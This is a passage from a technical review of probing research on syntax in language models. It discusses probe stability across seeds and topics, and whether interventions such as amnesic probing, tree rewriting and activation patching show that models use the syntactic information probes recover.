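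This is good evidence that syntax scores can be stable across seeds, but it covers only part of the hypothesis, because neither the BERT probes nor the GPT-2 index had to recover a syntax tree. The probes labelled words one at a time, and the index compares whole sentences.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also looked within each task. Links between clauses levelled off later than links to function words, which fits the idea that complex structure is harder. But nouns kept improving after the other parts of speech had levelled off, and the names of people and organisations also kept improving. This may be because both have an open-ended vocabulary, which a model needs a lot of text to learn.

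Word frequency matters for stability too. Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a GPT-2-sized model five times and tracked its predictions of a million tokens in context. The models learned frequent tokens earlier, and their predictions of these tokens varied less, both between runs and from one checkpoint to the next late in training. Comparing a structural property of rare words with a lexical property of common ones could therefore show a difference in stability that is due to frequency rather than structure.

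### Accuracy across the literature

Graichen and colleagues pooled accuracy scores from 76 studies in 113 languages and fitted a regression to 1,577 of them. (Their main text gives the number as 1,557.) The regression allows for the type of model, the resources available for each language, and differences between studies. It gives these effects, in percentage points:

| Phenomenon | Effect on accuracy |
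|---|---|
| Part of speech and other lexical properties | +12 |
| Agreement | +11 |
| Dependency parsing | −4 (not significant) |
| Hierarchical structure, such as embedding and tree depth | −6 |

Lexical properties rank highest and hierarchical structure ranks lowest, as expected under the hypothesis. But agreement, which is a relation between words, ranks almost level with part of speech. A single study supplied 77% of the agreement scores, so the agreement result may not be typical.

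The regression is also weak evidence about probes, because Graichen and colleagues treat these scores as evidence of how models behave. In probing studies, they found no substantial difference between phenomena in how often researchers recovered the information.

The regression also does not measure variance, though accuracy and variance are related. With 1,000 independent test items, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points at 97% accuracy and 1.3 points at 80%. A harder property will therefore look less stable on a test of the same size, whether or not it is structural.

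### Rare relations in 33 languages

*Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, by Matsuda and Asahara, is among the clearest reports of unstable syntax. They studied 24 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B with treebanks in 33 languages. At each checkpoint, they trained a small set of added weights to make the model write out a sentence's parts of speech and dependency links as a table. This tests how well the model can learn to parse, which is slightly different from testing what a probe can read from frozen hidden states.

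Two relations appeared late and fluctuated a lot. The indirect object ("her" in "She gave her a book") was described as unstable in 30 of the 33 languages, and the clausal subject ("What she said" in "What she said surprised him") in 29.

The number of examples explains much of this, at least for indirect objects:

| Language | Indirect objects in training set | Indirect objects in test set | Learning curve |
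|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 10,424 | 1,425 | stable |
| Latvian | 6,141 | 874 | stable |
| Polish | 5,311 | 673 | unstable |
| Bulgarian | 2,818 | 336 | stable |
| English | 649 | 71 | unstable |
| German | 0 | 0 | unstable |

The three languages with stable curves are among the four with the most examples. Nine of the 30 "unstable" languages, including German, have no indirect objects in their test sets, so their curves can't show anything about stability.

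The evidence on clausal subjects is less clear. Swedish was stable with only 249 training examples, while Czech had 4,870 and was not among the stable languages, although the researchers used only about a third of the Czech training data. Matsuda and Asahara conclude that the instability comes partly from scarce data, along with inconsistent annotation and the difficulty of the relations themselves. Most of their results also come from a single run. The English test set has only 25 clausal subjects, so three more errors would lower the score by 12 points.

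The same experiments contain counterexamples. In English, the model learned several other relations between clauses smoothly, including relative and adverbial clauses. In French, the part-of-speech label for subordinating conjunctions (words like "because") remained somewhat unstable, even though it applies to single words.

### New topics and new words

A probe can also lose accuracy when the subject matter changes. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, measured this with arguments about eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. They trained linear probes for dependencies, parts of speech, named entities (names of people, places and organisations, and expressions such as dates) and an argument's stance for or against something. They compared the probes' results on the training topics with their results on new ones.

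The table below shows average scores for eight models. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes. The last column uses five of the models and shows how much lower the score was for items absent from the training data than for all items.

| Task | Same topics | New topics | Drop | Extra drop on unseen items, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 29.3 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
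| Part of speech | 65.9 | 65.4 | 0.5 | 14.0 |
| Named entities | 46.3 | 41.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Stance | 52.9 | 41.9 | 11.0 | – |

When the topic changed, scores for dependencies fell much less than scores for named entities or stance, which depend more on vocabulary. This suggests that structure is not generally harder to read stably. Dependency scores started low and so had less room to fall, but they also fell least in proportion, by 4% compared with 10% for named entities and 21% for stance.

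On unseen items, part of speech fell by 14 points and dependencies by less than two, but this comparison is unfair to part of speech and so is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. An unseen item in the part-of-speech task was a completely new word, whereas an unseen pair in the dependency task could contain a very familiar word such as "of". The dependency probe was also given the two words, so it did not have to find the tree.

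One result from the same experiments suggests the opposite. Waldis and colleagues fine-tuned five of the models to identify stance and then trained new probes on them. With training and test data from the same topics, dependency scores fell by 16.6 points, about half of their original value. Part-of-speech scores fell by 32.6 points and named-entity scores by only 12.1, so syntactic information survived fine-tuning less well than information about names.

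This is evidence about forgetting more than about stability. Fine-tuning pushes a model to change what it represents, which a new seed does not, and stance depends more on meaning than on grammar. Part of speech also suffered badly here, so the results again do not separate structural properties from lexical ones.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

These results leave the hypothesis open. Structural properties are often harder to probe, and rare relations give erratic scores, but where researchers compared seeds or topics directly, syntax held up well. A proper test would ask a lexical and a structural question about the same words in the same sentences. For example, a probe could receive the hidden state of the word in bold:

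| Sentence | Is it an animal? | Is it the subject? |
|---|---|---|
| The **mouse** by the lamp moves | yes | yes |
| The lamp by the **mouse** moves | yes | no |
| The **lamp** by the mouse moves | no | yes |
| The mouse by the **lamp** moves | no | no |

Both questions have two equally common answers, and the words are equally frequent. The word's identity is enough to answer the lexical question but doesn't help with the structural one. However, the subject always comes first in these four sentences, so a probe could find it from position alone. Adding sentences such as "By the lamp the mouse moves" would remove that clue, but "by" would still identify the noun that isn't the subject. A classifier that uses only the word and its neighbours, without a language model, would show how much such clues help. More varied sentences could then reduce them.

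The two probes should also start from similar accuracy, because a less accurate probe has a larger sampling error and a lower critical noise. Making the lexical question harder would be a better way to match them than giving the lexical probe fewer training examples, which could itself make that probe less stable.

Using the same layer for both questions would bias the comparison. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify each token from its hidden state in several recent models. The probes did well in the earliest layers and worse around the middle, where studies most often find syntax easiest to recover. Testing both at a middle layer could therefore favour the structural question. Researchers could instead choose the best layer for each question, with the precautions described earlier.

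Researchers could then change the seeds, the sentences and the wording one at a time, as in the previous section, and compare the spread of the two scores. A noise test would need rescaled hidden states, with noise added in the same way for both questions. For example, noise added to each word before averaging over a sentence has a much smaller effect than noise added to the average, because independent noise partly cancels out.

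Whole trees need a further comparison, because the example above covers only one word at a time. A researcher could compare the links in a sentence with the parts of speech of all its words, scoring both per item and per sentence. For a structural probe, the choice of score would also matter in a noise test. Independent noise raises every predicted squared distance by the same amount on average, 2σ² times the sum of the squared entries of *B*. This shift makes the distances wrong but doesn't change the tree, because the same words remain nearest to each other. UUAS would fall only because of the random variation around that average.

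## Does the model use the syntax that a probe finds?

A probe could recover the same tree under every seed even if the language model didn't use that tree when predicting "moves" or "move". To find evidence that the model uses the tree, researchers either compare probe scores with the model's grammatical predictions or change the hidden states and see whether those predictions change.

### Do better trees go with better choices?

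Agarwal and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 32 open models of up to eight billion parameters. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, whose minimal pairs come from templates and cover 13 grammatical phenomena. One is anaphor agreement, where a word like "themselves" has to match the noun it refers to ("The cats licked themselves", not "The cats licked itself"). Models like BERT don't predict sentences from left to right, so the researchers scored sentences with them by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the hidden words.

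They trained structural, orthogonal and head-word probes on automatically parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's context-free input vector from its hidden state. They then applied the best probe for each model to BLiMP's grammatical sentences and fitted this formula to the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score

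A model with better hidden states might do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe to predict the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech. A word's GloVe vector is the same in every sentence, so this task doesn't require syntax. Adding the control probe's score to the formula shows how much of any relationship between the two measures may come from the general quality of the hidden states.

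Over the whole of BLiMP, none of the syntactic probes predicted accuracy to a significant degree:

| Probe | β₁ | Adjusted R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | −0.033 | 0.998 |

A slope of 0.133 means that if one model's UUAS is ten points higher than another's, the formula predicts a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher. For subject–verb agreement, where one would expect trees to matter most, the slopes were slightly negative and not significant.

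The one exception was anaphor agreement, where the structural probe explained about 27% of the variation between models and the orthogonal probe 36%. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because their control probe, which has no syntactic task, also explained 30% of the variation in one set of tests, those of irregular word forms. If a control probe can predict one grammatical benchmark, an isolated correlation is poor evidence that syntax explains behaviour. The researchers also ran many tests, and their correction for this may not have removed every false positive.

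The control probe's success makes some sense, though, because a model has to learn irregular forms word by word, and the control probe measures how well the hidden states preserve information about words. Adding the control to the formula for anaphor agreement also left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged. A better reason for doubt is that the head-word probe, trained on the same trees, showed no relationship with anaphor agreement.

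### Finding the link that matters

UUAS counts every link in a sentence, and most of them are unrelated to the error in a given pair. Agarwal and colleagues therefore chose four difficult sets of pairs and checked only the critical link. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", this is the link between "prints" and "aggravate". Two of the sets tested agreement, and two tested questions in which a word like "what" belongs with a later verb.

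If the model relied on the link the probe reads, it should tend to judge a pair correctly when the probe finds the link and wrongly when the probe misses it. For most models, the model's judgment and the probe's result matched in this way on only 40% to 60% of the pairs in three of the four sets.

That sounds like chance, but a match rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the probe finds a share *a* of the links, the model judges a share *b* of the pairs correctly, and the two are unrelated, the expected match rate is

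*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.7, this gives 0.54. But the rate can also be low when the two are closely related. If the model judges 95% of pairs correctly and the probe finds half of the links, they can match on at most 55%. A more informative test would compare the model's accuracy on sentences where the probe found the link with its accuracy on the others.

The researchers made a similar comparison with whole trees, testing whether UUAS was higher for the pairs that a model judged correctly. The difference was significant for at least five models in only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets.

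### What a correlation across models can show

These results show that UUAS is not a safe substitute for a test of grammatical behaviour. They are less informative about whether any one model uses the trees that a probe finds in it.

With 32 models, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant. The structural probe's regression corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.57. The study therefore rules out a very strong relationship between trees and choices but not a moderate one. The true interval is probably wider, because many of the models belong to the same families, such as the four sizes of GPT-2.

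Even a precisely measured correlation of zero would not show whether models use the syntax that a probe finds. Suppose that two models both identify the subject before choosing a verb form, but only one stores the link in a way that a linear map can extract. They would behave the same but differ in UUAS. A positive correlation would not settle the question either, because if larger models did everything better, the probe's trees and the models' verb choices would improve together even if no model used the trees.

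### Who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave"?

Lu and colleagues compared probes and behaviour on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who is to leave, which linguists call object control. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who is to leave, which they call subject control. Choosing the noun nearest to "leave" correctly identifies who is to leave only in the first sentence.

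They wrote 48 such items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, half of them with subject control. For each item, they measured how well seven models distinguished the right person from the wrong one at three levels:

- *Behaviour.* The model chooses between the two names, either as the answer to a question or in a paraphrase.
- *Readout.* The researchers apply the model's own output map, which normally turns the last layer into word scores, to an earlier layer and see which name scores higher.
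- *Probe.* A linear classifier predicts the right person from the hidden states of the names, the verb "leave", or some combination of these.

In all seven models, the best probe scored at least as high as the best readout, and the best readout scored at least as high as average behaviour. The largest gap was in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions. It answered 6 of the 24 subject-control questions correctly (0.250), while the probe scored 0.903. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes who is to leave but does not use this information in its output.

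Part of the ordering comes from how the scores were chosen. Behaviour is an average over two formats, while the readout score is the best of all the layers and the probe score is the best over all layers and five combinations of words. If every measurement on a 40-layer model were at chance, with independent errors, then on 48 items behaviour would average 50%, the best of 40 readouts about 66%, and the best of 200 probes about 70%. The inflation would be smaller with real layers, as noted earlier. It could explain the gap in the weakest model, Gemma-4 E4B, which scored 0.562 on behaviour and 0.604 on both the readout and the probe, but it can't explain a probe score of 0.903.

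A more serious problem is that the probe could learn which verbs go with which answer. All eight German subject-control items use "versprach" ("promised"). Lu and colleagues tested for this by leaving out every item with a given verb during training and then testing the probe on those items. They also repeated the behavioural test with the order of the options balanced. These are the subject-control results for two of the models:

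| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | Qwen3-14B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | 0.250 | 0.792 |
| Choosing the paraphrase | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| Two tests with balanced option order | 0.500 and 0.646 | 0.938 and 0.958 |
| Best probe | 0.903 | 1.000 |
| Probe on verbs absent from its training data | at least 0.30 lower | 0.889 |

The small model has the largest gap between its probe's performance and its own answers, but the probe seems to rely on recognising the verb. The large model's probe generalises to new verbs, but with balanced options the model answers nearly as well as its best probe. The small model therefore provides the weakest evidence for information that is encoded but unused, despite having the largest gap. However, the large model's low paraphrase score shows that its success depends on how it is asked.

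Lu and colleagues suggest that models fall back on the nearest noun when they answer. That fits the small model's score of 0.250, which is well below chance. But the same model without instruction training had the opposite bias on these questions, scoring 0.708 on subject control and 0.375 on object control.

### Probes for grammaticality

Other researchers have trained probes to judge whether a whole sentence is grammatical. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books. Where possible, they made a damaged copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies. Its input was the hidden state of the last token (usually a full stop), which can draw on the entire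 sentence.

They tested the probe on sentences with more natural errors and compared it with string probability, the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of a sentence. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for Llama-3.1-8B. The first row is the share of minimal pairs judged correctly. The other rows give the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 0.5.

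| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, in pairs | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
| BLiMP, any two sentences | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA, a collection of acceptability judgements | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

The probe's advantage is larger for unmatched sentences because string probability also depends on how common the words are and how likely the events described are. For the same reason, string probability did better than the probe on pairs where both sentences were grammatical but only one was plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". If the probe had only learned to detect unlikely sentences, it should have done well on these pairs too.

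Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and took the difference between the two averages, θ. The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · *x* is above zero, where *x* is the sentence's centred hidden state. The training sentences came from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook.

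On BLiMP pairs, this probe did up to 13.4 points worse than string probability in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. It may have done worse overall partly because it used only the last layer, whereas Wang and colleagues chose the best layer for each model.

Li and Kim also tested whether the probe relies on probability. They trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe that relied on probability would label the test sentences backwards. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. The probes also detected an error from the word where the sentence became ungrammatical, not from the word before it.

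### Why grammaticality is easier to match than trees

These probes have an easier task than a structural probe in one respect, because they learn the same distinction that BLiMP tests. A tree isn't enough to make that distinction. "The mouse by the cats moves" and "The mouse by the cats move" have identical trees, so a structural probe could recover both perfectly without showing which is wrong. To choose the right sentence, the model also has to represent that "mouse" is singular and compare this with the verb. It can represent the tree well and still fail at either step.

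A grammaticality probe can also succeed without relying on a syntax tree. It could add up signs of a problem from different parts of the sentence, such as an odd word sequence or a verb that clashes with a noun. Li and Kim acknowledge that nobody has yet linked the direction they found to a model's syntactic representations.

The two lines of research also address different questions. Agarwal and colleagues examined whether probe scores predict which models do well, and on which sentences, while the grammaticality studies compared how well a probe and string probability judge sentences. In the six models that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation between probe scores and string probabilities on BLiMP was only 0.23 to 0.31. That supports their claim that the probe measures something other than probability, but it also means that the probe's score predicts the model's output poorly. Researchers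 have to intervene to find out whether the output depends on what the probe detects.

### Removing what a probe reads

The simplest intervention is to delete the information and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT-base:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove from every hidden state the directions that the probe uses.
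3. Train a new probe on what is left, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the altered hidden states on to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

For a probe with a single direction *w* of length 1, the removal step is

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

If *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), then *w* · *h* = 2 and *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score for *h*′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Every other hidden state also scores 0 after the same change, so the score no longer distinguishes between them.

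Removing many directions from a hidden state damages it regardless of what those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output step. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

Here are the results for the last layer, in percentages. The last three columns show how many words BERT predicted correctly, compared with 94% before the intervention.

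| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | After removal | After random removal | With labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

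The result for part of speech is the clearest. Random removal lowers accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 32 for targeted removal, and adding the labels back reverses the drop. BERT's output step therefore seems to depend on part of speech.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that link types matter for prediction, but the evidence for this is weak. To remove link types, they removed 738 of the hidden states' 768 dimensions, which destroys almost everything. Removing random dimensions does nearly as much harm, and giving the link types back to the model doesn't fully undo the damage. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.7% after both targeted and random removal.

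A probe's success in finding phrase boundaries does not establish that the model uses them. Linear probes found them with over 83% accuracy, yet removing them from the last layer did not make the model's predictions worse. The model may have used them earlier, though, because its predictions got somewhat worse when the word was hidden and the researchers removed phrase boundaries from one of the middle layers. A probe on the last layer can evidently find information that the model no longer needs.

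Removing a property also affects some words much more than others. When the words were hidden from BERT, removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT then replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". An average over all words would not show that most of the damage is to grammatical words.

Deletion can also be incomplete. The method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A model may therefore use a property even if the intervention has no effect.

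None of the properties in this study records which word depends on which, so the results don't show whether BERT uses a tree.

### Rewriting the tree

Tucker, Qian and Levy used probes to change the tree itself in *What if This Modified That?* (2021). They took sentences with two possible structures, such as this one:

She saw the mouse and the cat ___ asleep.

A sentence such as "She saw the dog and the cat ___ asleep" has two possible parse trees. If "the cat" starts a new clause, the missing word is "was". If she saw that both animals were asleep, the missing word is "were". In one experiment, researchers adjusted the model's hidden states until a probe recovered one of the two trees from them, passed the adjusted states through the remaining layers, and checked which words the model now gave higher probability.

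With a three-layer distance probe, the model's predictions shifted as expected from the syntax. When the researchers imposed the plural tree at layers 6 to 14, among others, plural words became significantly more probable. This is better evidence about trees than the deletion experiments provide, because the researchers changed which words belonged together and the model changed its choice of verb accordingly.

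The effect depended on the probe. A linear distance probe worked less well, and a depth probe produced no consistent change. Agarwal and colleagues add that these effects did not hold reliably across models. Success with a flexible probe is also harder to interpret, because the adjustment might change more than the tree. For example, it might change whether the model represents the subject as plural.

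An intervention that doesn't change the model's output is ambiguous too, because a model may store the same information more than once. Suppose that a hidden state has two components, *a* and *b*, which are both +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and that later layers use only *b*. A probe that reads only *a* is perfectly accurate, but changing *a* from +1 to −1 reverses the probe's answer and leaves the model's output unchanged. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the subject's grammatical number.

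*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), a follow-up by Tucker and colleagues, addresses this with dropout probes, which are trained with a random part of the hidden state set to zero for each batch. In the example above, a probe that relied on *a* alone would fail whenever *a* was missing, so it has to learn to use *b* as well. Adjusting the hidden state to change this probe's answer then changes both numbers, including the one the model uses. The results were similar over a wide range of dropout rates.

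A probe that uses everything related to syntax reduces the risk of missing a real effect but raises the risk of finding a false one, because it also uses things that merely accompany syntax, such as a word's position or its usual meaning. If the model's output depends on those, changing them will change the output even if the model does not use the tree. Elazar and colleagues face the same trade-off. They remove directions until no linear probe works, which deals with duplicate copies of the same information, but for link types this meant removing nearly the whole hidden state.

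### Patching hidden states from another sentence

Activation patching needs no probe. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts:

- The linguist will see the student. The student will be seen by the ___
- The actor will see the student. The student will be seen by the ___

The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then repeats the second run with one hidden state copied from the first. If the model now answers "linguist", the copied state carried the information that determined the answer. Copying the subject's hidden state worked best in early layers, and copying the final token's worked best in late layers. By then the information had moved to the final token, where the model produces its answer. A probe might still find the information in the subject's late hidden states, although the answer depended more on the copy at the final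 token.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and six models by patching the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They prompted directly for a verb form, using the pattern "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]". The pronoun in the clean prompt required one form, such as the third person, and the pronoun in the corrupted prompt required another.

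They measured the model's preference, Δ, as the score of the clean form's last token minus the score of the corrupted form's last token. The effect of copying a head's output from the clean run into the corrupted one is

recovery = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

If Δ is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and −1 after patching, the head has restored (−1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2 of the preference.

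Repeating this for every head gives a map of where agreement happens in a model. The maps were similar across languages that mark person or number on the verb. English marks only the third person singular in the present tense, and its maps were more like those of the other languages only in those cases. The heads that mattered most in two languages also tended to attend to the same parts of the prompt in both.

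This is causal evidence that models carry person and number from the subject to the verb, in partly the same way across languages, but not that they use a syntax tree. The pronoun always comes directly before the verb form, so a model could find the subject by position alone. A test of structure would need prompts such as "The mouse by the cats", where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. Gidi and colleagues also kept only prompts that the models completed correctly, and they acknowledge that their findings may not extend to ordinary sentences.

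Redundancy also affects patching. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, patching only one may change little, so both can look unimportant on the map.

Lu and colleagues combined patching with their probes. They first added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, to push the model towards the right person. This corrected none of the 18 subject-control questions the model had got wrong, even at large strengths. They then patched in hidden states from other items of the same kind. To allow for the disturbance that any patch causes, they subtracted the success rate of patches taken from items the model had answered wrongly.

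In two models without instruction training, patching helped most at or near the layer where the probe was most accurate. In two instruction-tuned models, it helped most about ten layers later. In the smaller of these, the gain rose from −0.05 at layer 20 to a peak of 0.37 at layer 26. The layer where a probe succeeds can therefore be far from the layer where the model uses the information. The exact distance is uncertain because the estimate comes from 24 subject-control items and a search over many layers.

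A patch can also change more than the property of interest, and a simple score may not reflect this. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the log ratio of the probabilities of a verb's singular and plural forms, such as "moves" and "move". The final measure also penalises other changes, because a patch that affects only number should change the verb's form but not which verb the model prefers. Without such a penalty, a patch that made "moves" a hundred times more likely than "move" could score well even if it made both forms almost impossible.
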